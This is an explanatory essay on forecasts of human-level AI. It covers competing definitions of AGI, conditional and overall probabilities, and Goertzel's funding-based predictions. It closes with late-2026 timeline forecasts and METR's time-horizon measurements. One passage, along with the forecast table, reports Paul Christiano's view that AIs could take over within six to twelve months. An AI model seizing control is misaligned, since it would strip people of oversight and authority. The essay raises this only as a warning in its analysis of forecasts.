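# Human-level AI within a decade: the forecasts and the conditions they depend on, from funding to focus

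## What does it mean to say that human-level AI could arrive within a decade if certain conditions hold?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Many forecasts that it will arrive within about ten years depend on a condition. Around 2009, some researchers thought a few million dollars for the right team might be enough. Forecasters in late 2026 assume companies will spend hundreds of billions, and often add the condition that nobody deliberately slows the work. A person can firmly believe that AGI would arrive within ten years if somebody paid for it, yet think it unlikely to arrive by then because they doubt anyone will pay.

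### Narrow AI and AGI

AGI got its name by contrast with narrow AI, which does one task or one kind of task. The policy researcher Helen Toner, who argued in 2026 that the term AGI has outlived its usefulness, gives the examples of programs that recognise zip codes, detect credit card fraud or filter spam. Most AI was narrow when the term AGI appeared in the early 2000s. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that Pei Wang published in 2007 and still updates, recounts that the field set out to build thinking machines, found this very hard, and mostly turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of the researchers who kept the old goal see AGI as simply the original AI with a G added.

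Generality and skill are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a 2026 article for Scientific American, Musser points out that the first large language models (programs that pick up a good deal about the world by learning to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. So "human-level" leaves open how many kinds of work the system must manage and which humans it has to match at them.

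People fill those gaps differently, so the same system can pass or fail. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4, could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a much higher standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and checks it with adapted human psychological tests in ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, stresses that the system must match the adult across the whole range of abilities, so excellent scores in some areas don't make up for failures in others. The models of 2025 were very weak at storing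 long-term memories.

A third family of definitions is based on the work a system can do. OpenAI has used "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd's similar test, in *Do we already have AGI?*, is whether you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. He thought the answer was clearly no for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, even though it was superhuman in some respects. Because OpenAI's definition requires autonomy, a system that answered every test question when prompted but couldn't run a project by itself would fail it, though it might well pass the psychological definition.

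Even a single company can use more than one definition. Toner quotes Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks, and co-founder Demis Hassabis's definition of it as a system with *all* the cognitive capabilities humans have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, is closer to Hassabis's definition because it lists human mental abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

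The disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. The society's own comparison shows why that matters. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a system works out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between requests. Someone who defines general intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills efficiently has a decent case for calling that AGI, though the test's makers warn that a top score doesn't prove it. But if AGI means a replacement for most workers, Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, suggests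 it hasn't arrived yet.

The choice of definition matters because, as Toner points out, AI has improved very unevenly and so could meet some definitions long before others. Wang goes further and calls claims that AGI has arrived, or will in a given year, "only personal opinions". That seems right when the speaker leaves AGI undefined, but too harsh when a forecaster predicts a date for a particular milestone.

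### Timelines and median dates

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Careful forecasters assign probabilities to a range of dates, and others usually quote the median date, by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level.

The median can hide a lot. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published their dates for an "Automated Coder", AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human programmers. Lifland's median was January 2030. But he also gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, and didn't reach 90% until October 2070. "Lifland says 2030" would be accurate and would leave out forty years of doubt on the late side. (The group has since moved its forecasts earlier.)

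When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year also comes before the median. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AGI, although their medians were somewhat later. They eventually added a note to the scenario to prevent misunderstandings.

### Conditional and overall forecasts

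A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast doesn't estimate how likely a slowdown is, which an overall forecast would have to take into account.

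The two are joined by a standard rule of probability. Write C for the condition:

P(AGI) = P(AGI given C) × P(C) + P(AGI given not C) × P(not C)

The overall chance of AGI within a decade is the chance of AGI if the condition holds times the chance that it holds, plus the chance of AGI if the condition fails times the chance that it fails.

Here is an invented example. A researcher thinks a project has an 80% chance of reaching AGI within ten years if it gets its funding, and a 20% chance that somebody gets there anyway if it doesn't. The researcher also thinks there is a 30% chance that the funding comes. Then:

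P(AGI) = 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38

The overall forecast is 38%. A newspaper that reports "researcher sees 80% chance of AGI within ten years" has more than doubled it by leaving out the "if", perhaps without meaning to mislead. Its readers would think AGI is very likely within ten years, when the researcher thinks it probably won't arrive by then.

If human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving within a decade with funding and a 20% chance without it, the overall forecast depends on how likely the funding is. The forecast is 26% if the chance of funding is 10%, 50% if it is 50%, and 74% if it is 90%. It would be 80% only if funding were certain. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give very different forecasts because they disagree about whether investors will fund it.

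Conditional forecasts are still useful. A donor deciding whether to fund the project wants to know what happens if the money arrives, and a government considering a slowdown wants to know what happens without one. The overall figure would help either of them less. But funders tend to pick projects that already look promising, so the arrival of funding may be partly a sign that the work was going well. If so, the difference between 80% and 20% overstates the effect of the money itself.

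### What a testable forecast has to include

A condition also makes a forecast harder to prove wrong. Suppose someone says in 2027 that AGI will come within ten years "with adequate funding". If it hasn't come by 2037, the forecaster can reply that the funding was never adequate, and nobody can show otherwise because the forecaster never specified an amount. The condition "if no technical obstacle appears" is worse, because any failure to build AGI can be taken as evidence of an obstacle. The forecast then amounts to the claim that AGI will arrive unless something stops it.

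To make the forecast checkable, the forecaster has to state the milestone, the date and the condition, including the sum of money if the condition is funding. For example, a forecaster might say that if one project receives at least $50 million a year from 2027 to 2031, there is an 80% chance that by the end of 2032 it will have a system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten areas of *A Definition of AGI*. Outsiders could check every part of that forecast but still might not learn much from it. If the project doesn't get the money, the forecast goes untested, and if it gets the money but misses the milestone, that may be the one-in-five outcome the forecaster allowed for. It takes a series of such forecasts to tell whether someone is good at making them.

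Checking also requires things that people can measure. Money reaches an AI model largely as **compute**, the amount of calculation that developers use to train, test or run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts compute in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. **Effective compute** is that amount adjusted for better methods. If researchers find a way to get the same result from half the calculation, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. In Epoch AI's forecasting model, investment and hardware prices determine the physical amount, and progress in methods then scales it up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, quotes three estimates of how long the compute needed for a given result takes to halve, ranging from six to eight months. At eight months,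 the same chips provide eight times as much effective compute after two years, so effective compute can grow quickly even on a flat budget.

One common measure of results is the **time horizon**, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers gave 170 tasks to people and to AI models, timed the people who succeeded, and fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure isn't how long a model can work alone, and that it doesn't carry over to office work in general because it covers mainly software, machine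 learning and cybersecurity. For tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) checks one of her own forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and the same chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of roughly 5 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which was below her median. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also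 from METR, wrote that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure too.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) is another self-assessment. It puts real progress at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. These assessments test forecasts in a world where the funding did arrive, so they can't show how much later things would have happened without it.

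### Five conditions

Forecasts of AGI within a decade lean on five conditions, sometimes without mentioning them:

- There is enough money, and it keeps coming.
- Developers have the physical and political means to use it. They need chips, electricity and sites for data centres, and they need governments and companies not to choose a slowdown.
- No technical obstacle turns up that lasts however much anyone spends.
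- AI itself helps with the research. A forecast may not strictly need this, but it could relax the first condition, because each dollar would then buy more progress.
- The team can concentrate on general intelligence, without dividing its time between that and narrow products.

These conditions aren't independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities doesn't give the chance that they all hold. A persistent technical obstacle would scare off investors, for example, and good AI researchers might get around a shortage of money. Treating the conditions as independent can make AGI within the decade look unlikely, since five independent conditions at 80% each would all hold only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If one condition fails, AGI may still arrive by another route or a few years late, and an overall forecast has to include the chance that it still arrives within the decade.

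## Who said that a few million dollars would be enough, and what happened?

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, has been making conditional forecasts for twenty years. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", by which he meant ten years if people really tried. The singularity is the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and goes on improving itself. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported, he told the audience that only seven of the ten years were left. He finished by asking for money and programmers.

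Over the next few years, Goertzel and a few colleagues replaced the vague condition "if people really tried" with sums of money, which makes their forecasts easier to examine than most from that period.

### The forecasts and their prices

Goertzel (2007) suggested that powerful AGI was quite possible by 2020 if somebody made a concerted effort to fund the field. He thought it could take five years with his own system, Novamente, given enough funding and if everything went right. He expected copying the brain to take until around 2040, because neuroscientists understood so little about higher thought. Programmers who only borrowed ideas from cognitive science wouldn't have to wait for neuroscience to advance, but he admitted that their approach was riskier, since the designs might fail. Novamente was then about 40% built. It had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only just acquired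 three full-time staff.

In a 2009 interview, he gave an 80% chance of AGI within ten years with generous funding, which he put at $3 million a year. That comes to about $30 million over the decade. At existing funding, he gave a 70% chance within twenty years. He therefore expected a lack of money to delay AGI by something like a decade, though we can't tell exactly how long because the two forecasts differ in probability as well as date.

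Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, put the figure at about $10 million the same year. His design combined deep learning, in which many-layered networks learn which features of the data matter, with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Peter Voss, who coined the term AGI with Goertzel and Shane Legg, thought AGI was highly likely given sufficient funding, a condition too vague to check.

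Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, used to publish a forecast at the end of each year. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes the last one, which gave a spread of dates with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". The forecast doesn't mention money. Legg was forecasting what the whole world would do and apparently took it for granted that somebody would pay, whereas Goertzel was forecasting what one design could do if somebody funded it.

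### What $25 million was supposed to buy

In 2010 Goertzel worked out a full budget. He had just finished a 900-page book, written with colleagues, about a design called CogPrime, which his group was building as open-source software under the name OpenCog. He wanted the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress:

- ten AI programmers
- five programmers to make the software run efficiently across many machines
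- five people for robotics
- five people to build a virtual world for the AI to learn in
- five support staff, including two testers and a "Minister of Information" to look after the documentation
- Goertzel, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager

That makes 33 people. At an average of $130,000 a year each, including overheads:

33 × $130,000 = $4.29 million a year

He estimated the cost at $4.3 million a year, rounded that up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office, and assumed five years of work, for a total of $25 million. He put the total at $35 million in Silicon Valley, but thought he could do it in Brazil or China for $13 million, or $10 million if he hired more people locally.

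Goertzel's $25 million was meant to pay for an "AGI toddler", so remembering the forecast as "human-level AI for $25 million" leaves out a step. The toddler would control a robot or a virtual body, and could respond sensibly when asked to build something surprising out of blocks. Goertzel's best guess was that this would take five years, but he allowed for anything from three to eight. He suspected that getting from the toddler to an AI scientist might not take much longer, but he did not estimate what that step would cost.

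Salaries take up about 86% of the $5 million, which leaves roughly $700,000 a year for the office and all the hardware. Goertzel believed that the computers of 2010 were good enough and that he lacked programmers. The small hardware budget looks especially strange now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

There were reasons for doubt at the time, too. Goertzel had already had a bigger team than the one he was asking for: his company Webmind employed 45 people on AGI research between 1998 and 2001. He said that this had been valuable partly for teaching him what *not* to do, and that he had been refining the design ever since. He also estimated in 2010 that his group had implemented about 40% of CogPrime, the same share that he had given for Novamente almost four years earlier. Both figures were rough, and the design may well have grown in between. (He also complained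 that paying customers had largely determined which parts got built.)

Goertzel attributed his lack of funding to skepticism among AI experts. He had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford to give $10 million or $25 million, and many of them were respectful and interested. But a donor who asked the AI expert at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel thought he needed a demonstration startling enough to do for AGI what Sputnik did for spaceflight, but he couldn't build one without the money.

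In 2013 he forecast human-level AI by 2025, provided the funding came and no strange hitches arose. The second condition is as hard to test as "if no technical obstacle appears".

### What other AGI researchers expected from more money

In March 2009 Goertzel and two co-authors also surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who work directly on general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others ran or worked in research groups at independent organisations and companies, and one was a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research.

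People in the survey estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. For each, they gave a best guess and a range of dates with probabilities. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers for the Turing test as a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

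So even at a conference of enthusiasts, the typical respondent thought AGI within a decade unlikely, if passing the Turing test counts as AGI, which it may not. When people asked which version of the test the survey meant, the interviewers suggested a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test through trickery. The respondents also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, since a machine pretending to be human has to hide its superior abilities. Another made a good guess about how language models would later affect school tests, warning that a program might pass third-grade exams thanks to advances in language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

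The survey then asked people to imagine $100 billion a year going into AGI research, which moved their predicted dates by only a few years. (Because of a typo, some of them read $1 billion instead.) Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and that massive funding wouldn't produce those any sooner. Several thought it would slow progress, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. Others pointed to well-funded failures such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which followed a single approach. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) stresses that the doubts were greatest about money concentrated on relatively few approaches. Several people would have preferred to give many groups modest grants.

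This is compatible with Goertzel's view that money would save about a decade, because he was talking about the first $3 million a year and the survey was about the first $100 billion. Somebody could believe that a small team would succeed if it could pay its programmers, and that most of the $100 billion would be wasted. If AGI mainly needs a few good theorists, it should be cheap. The survey had no question about a budget of Goertzel's size, so we can't tell from it how many of his colleagues shared his view.

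Goertzel and colleagues argue that the researchers who doubted the value of massive funding were probably sincere, since they stood to gain from it. That's fair, although researchers in small groups could also have expected the billions to go to somebody else's approach. The doubts now look mistaken. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the scaling up of computation as a critical driver of AI capability, and a few dedicated theorists can't afford computation on that scale.

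### Did the money arrive?

For most of the period the funding didn't arrive. In 2010 Goertzel expected to be able to pay a handful of people, far fewer than 33, to work full-time on OpenCog for two years. He also had some graduate students at Xiamen University and a little money from his company's commercial projects.

In December 2017, Goertzel's new company, SingularityNET, sold digital tokens to the public. FinSMEs (2017) reported that it raised $36 million in less than a minute, after prospective buyers had asked to buy $361 million worth. Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had at last got "some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

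On paper, that comfortably covers the $25 million budget, even allowing for inflation since 2010. But SingularityNET had raised the money to build a marketplace where developers could buy and sell AI services, not to fund a team of 33 building CogPrime. It is unclear how much of it reached OpenCog. Buyers also paid in the cryptocurrency ether, according to a company email reposted as *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs*, so the dollar value depended on when the company sold the ether.

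There are three ways to explain why AGI didn't arrive on Goertzel's dates.

Nobody gave him $3 million a year in 2009 or $5 million a year in 2010, so the forecasts that depended on that funding were never tested. It would be unfair to count them as simply wrong. This defense is weaker after 2017. If a large part of the $36 million went to OpenCog, then by his own estimate of three to eight years the toddler should have appeared between about 2020 and 2025. TechRadar's 2024 interview *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad* still describes the successor to OpenCog as an attempt to build AGI. The forecast is defensible only if most of the money went elsewhere, which is quite possible.

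**The price was wrong.** Arel is the best example for this explanation. Today's leading models are deep networks that developers train further with reinforcement learning, so in broad terms he picked the right ingredients, though his own design combined them differently. But he underestimated the cost by several orders of magnitude. A cheaper route to AGI may still exist. The companies that succeeded with general-purpose AI had a lot of money and chose methods that make use of it, and nobody has shown that a cheaper method is impossible. But anyone who claims today that there is one has to explain why it hasn't been found when so many clever people would profit from finding it.

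**The design may have been wrong.** CogPrime was meant to combine several kinds of memory and several methods of learning and reasoning in one shared store of knowledge, so that each would make up for the others' weaknesses. A strong majority at AGI-09 also favoured designs that integrate many techniques. But the big advances have come mostly from one family of techniques, neural networks, on a huge scale. Goertzel still supports the idea, and told TechRadar that language models can be part of an AGI but that it also needs logical reasoning and a kind of creativity based on evolution. Nobody has built the full design with a full team, so its failure to produce AGI is only weak evidence that it couldn't.

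The second explanation seems the most useful for judging other forecasts. Goertzel's dates could have been wrong for any of the three reasons, but the idea that AGI needed only a few dozen salaries and a modest room of computers fits very badly with how general AI systems came about. He also chose the price himself. A forecaster who believes in a design will tend to be optimistic about its cost as well as its timing, and the condition "if somebody gives us $25 million" doesn't correct for that optimism.

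### The wider record of AI predictions

Goertzel was one of many who predicted human-level AI too early. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single year. The years varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen had already failed, and those were similar to the rest. The data gave little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check, only 12 came within five years of the predictor's expected death.

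They thought the poor record was unsurprising. People become good at predicting when they quickly find out whether they were right, and somebody who predicts AGI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out, if they ever do. Goertzel's toddler milestone would have been an improvement, because it was an intermediate step close enough that he and his funders could have learned something from missing it.

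Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress that comes from hard work and money. People are fairly good at predicting grind, because they can compare one large project with another, but they are bad at predicting insight. Budgeting 33 people for five years means treating AGI as grind, even though Goertzel acknowledged that several research problems, each worth a PhD thesis, still had to be solved. According to Armstrong and Sotala, a forecaster may treat AGI as grind only after making a good case that no new insights are needed.

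They gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem, because insight is so hard to foresee. They thought AGI could be even harder to date, because mathematicians could at least state the hypothesis clearly and lacked only the proof, whereas nobody knew which insights AGI would need.

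Their most quoted finding turned out to be a mistake. They had reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. But as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained, the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded *how* people arrived at their predictions, and had taken "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. As a result the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

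| Who made the prediction | Put AI 10–25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everybody else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, and one obvious reason is that people who think AGI is centuries away don't usually choose to work on it. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, adds that people are more likely to publish a prediction if the date is soon. Despite the correction, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* repeated the old finding in 2025 as evidence that AI forecasters have an "underwhelming track record".

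Surveys don't support the idea that AI predictions are always too early and that one should add a couple of decades to any date. In a 1972 poll in London, most respondents thought human-level AI was at least fifty years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys from then on, and most of their combined forecasts fall between 2035 and 2050. After 2016 the forecasts moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. In 2022 and 2023, the rapid improvement of language models surprised most experts, as the blog Planned Obsolescence found.

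Experts have predicted some smaller milestones too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their forecasts with what happened. They expected that in 2026 AI would write simple sorting programs and answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, but it did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. They also expected AI to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but neither had happened when Asterisk made the comparison.

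So the record, which is thin, justifies wide ranges of dates more than a correction in one direction. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that they were often worded too vaguely to check. By that standard, Goertzel deserves some credit for writing down a headcount and a salary.

### Goertzel's dates since then

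His forecasts, put side by side, show how the date moved:

| Year | Forecast | Condition | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Singularity in ten years | People really try | 2016 |
| 2007 | Powerful AGI quite possible | A concerted funding effort | 2020 |
| 2009 | 80% chance within ten years | $3 million a year | 2019 |
| 2009 | 70% chance within twenty years | Existing funding | 2029 |
| 2013 | Human-level AI | Funding, and no strange hitches | 2025 |
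| 2018 | Less than ten years | The core algorithms already exist | Before 2028 |
| 2024 | Three to five years | None stated | 2027–2029 |

Until 2018, his forecasts put AGI about ten years away, except that he allowed twenty years for a project that stayed poorly funded. Only his latest forecast puts it much closer. That forecast also has no funding condition, perhaps because other people were clearly paying for the work by 2024. The pessimistic forecast from 2009 has held up best, and it still has three years to run. But if AGI does arrive by 2029, that will hardly show that the funding available in 2009 was enough, because funding has changed so much since then.

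When Goertzel gave the estimate of three to five years, he noted that it roughly matched Kurzweil's long-standing date of 2029, and added that a breakthrough within one or two years wasn't impossible. He has given a more exact date only as a joke. At a 2018 conference in Prague, where 37% of those polled expected human-level AI within ten years, someone asked the speakers to name a date for fun. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* reports that Goertzel chose his 60th birthday, December 8, 2026 (three days away as of December 5). He said he would delay AGI until then so that he could have a great party.

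## How soon do forecasters now expect it, and how do they work out the date?

The best-known forecasts as of late 2026 put human-level AI, or something near it, between 2027 and the late 2030s. These forecasters hardly mention funding, which was Goertzel's main condition, and argue instead about how fast AI is improving. Their dates differ partly because they are forecasting different milestones.

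### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, published the most detailed of the short forecasts on November 10, 2026. Everyone who worked on it expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. That is a demanding standard for human-level AI, since *A Definition of AGI* requires only that AI match a well-educated adult.

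Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soonest of the group, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the group's forecasts most. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

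Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the group moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. If nobody slows the work and nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. He also thinks many people were only catching up in November with the fast internal progress the companies had been describing for months.

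Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. Christiano's takeover timeline is a warning about what might happen, not a median date for AGI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

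In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic later forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now only weeks away. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes the forecast as imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions, and argues that it probably won't come true.

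It is hard to know how much weight such forecasts deserve. People who run AI companies benefit when investors expect AGI soon, but they also see new models before anyone else. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a sensible argument for giving company researchers a little weight. If nobody at the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't happen by then, so the fact that some of them do expect it is some evidence that it will.

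### The case for a later date

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives a much later date. He told Wiblin (2026) in July that his median for "transformative AI" is 2038. He means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that has at least doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. He wants to date the moment when things are "really getting going", so an AI that beats humans at many things wouldn't count if there were only enough compute to run a few copies.

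Ord finds it credible that self-improving AI will set off an explosion of progress, but he doubts it will happen. He also thinks a superintelligent system might not be ready for most jobs. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job. Apple still wouldn't make that graduate chief executive, because they wouldn't know the company's culture or have lived through a business cycle. He guesses that moving up to senior-level work could take the system between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the delay by pooling their experience, but they can't experience events that haven't happened yet.

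This is a good reason to expect the economy to change later than the technology does. It is a weaker reason to expect a late Superhuman AI Researcher, because AI research involves many experiments that finish within hours or days and much less waiting for a business cycle. Ord's other reason applies directly to research. He thinks current models make more mistakes than users notice, and in July he expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation. Such models may still make progress if it mainly needs small tweaks, but he wasn't convinced that they could produce the rare creative ideas that might also be necessary.

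Ord can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he also finds it entirely plausible that it will arrive in the mid-2030s or later. He therefore wants governments to prepare for both, and objects when people act as though one date were certain. He gave his median four months before METR's report on Anthropic, so he may have changed it since.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
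| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months of November 2026 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
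| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |

### What METR measures

Many of the short forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which was about an hour in March 2025. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

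A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. Progress used to be slower, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, found that growth had already reached tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of companies' compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

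The extrapolation that makes people nervous is short. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly 6.2 times the 27 hours that models manage now:

log2(6.2) ≈ 2.6 doublings

2.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 9.5 months

On that trend, AI would succeed at month-long software tasks about half the time by about September 2027. On METR's original trend, in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every six or seven months, the date would be 2030.

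In early 2026, a main author on the original paper, writing for METR, complained that people overstate the precision of its horizon estimates. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to more than twenty, and the author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. People also can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

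Very long horizons are hard to interpret. METR's original tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with a human, whereas people who spend months on a project usually work with others. A three-year horizon could therefore mean either that an AI can do a person's job alone for three years, or that it can do the job only with the same feedback the person gets from a manager.

The tasks also favour work that a computer can grade. METR's November update added some tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters for the 2027 forecasts because a Superhuman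 AI Researcher would have to decide which research is worth doing, which looks more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

ErnestScribbler (2026), an outsider, rechecked METR's statistics in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as if it were exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in those times, and for people who tried and failed, changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that is a little over four months of progress, a small error in a forecast that spans years. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

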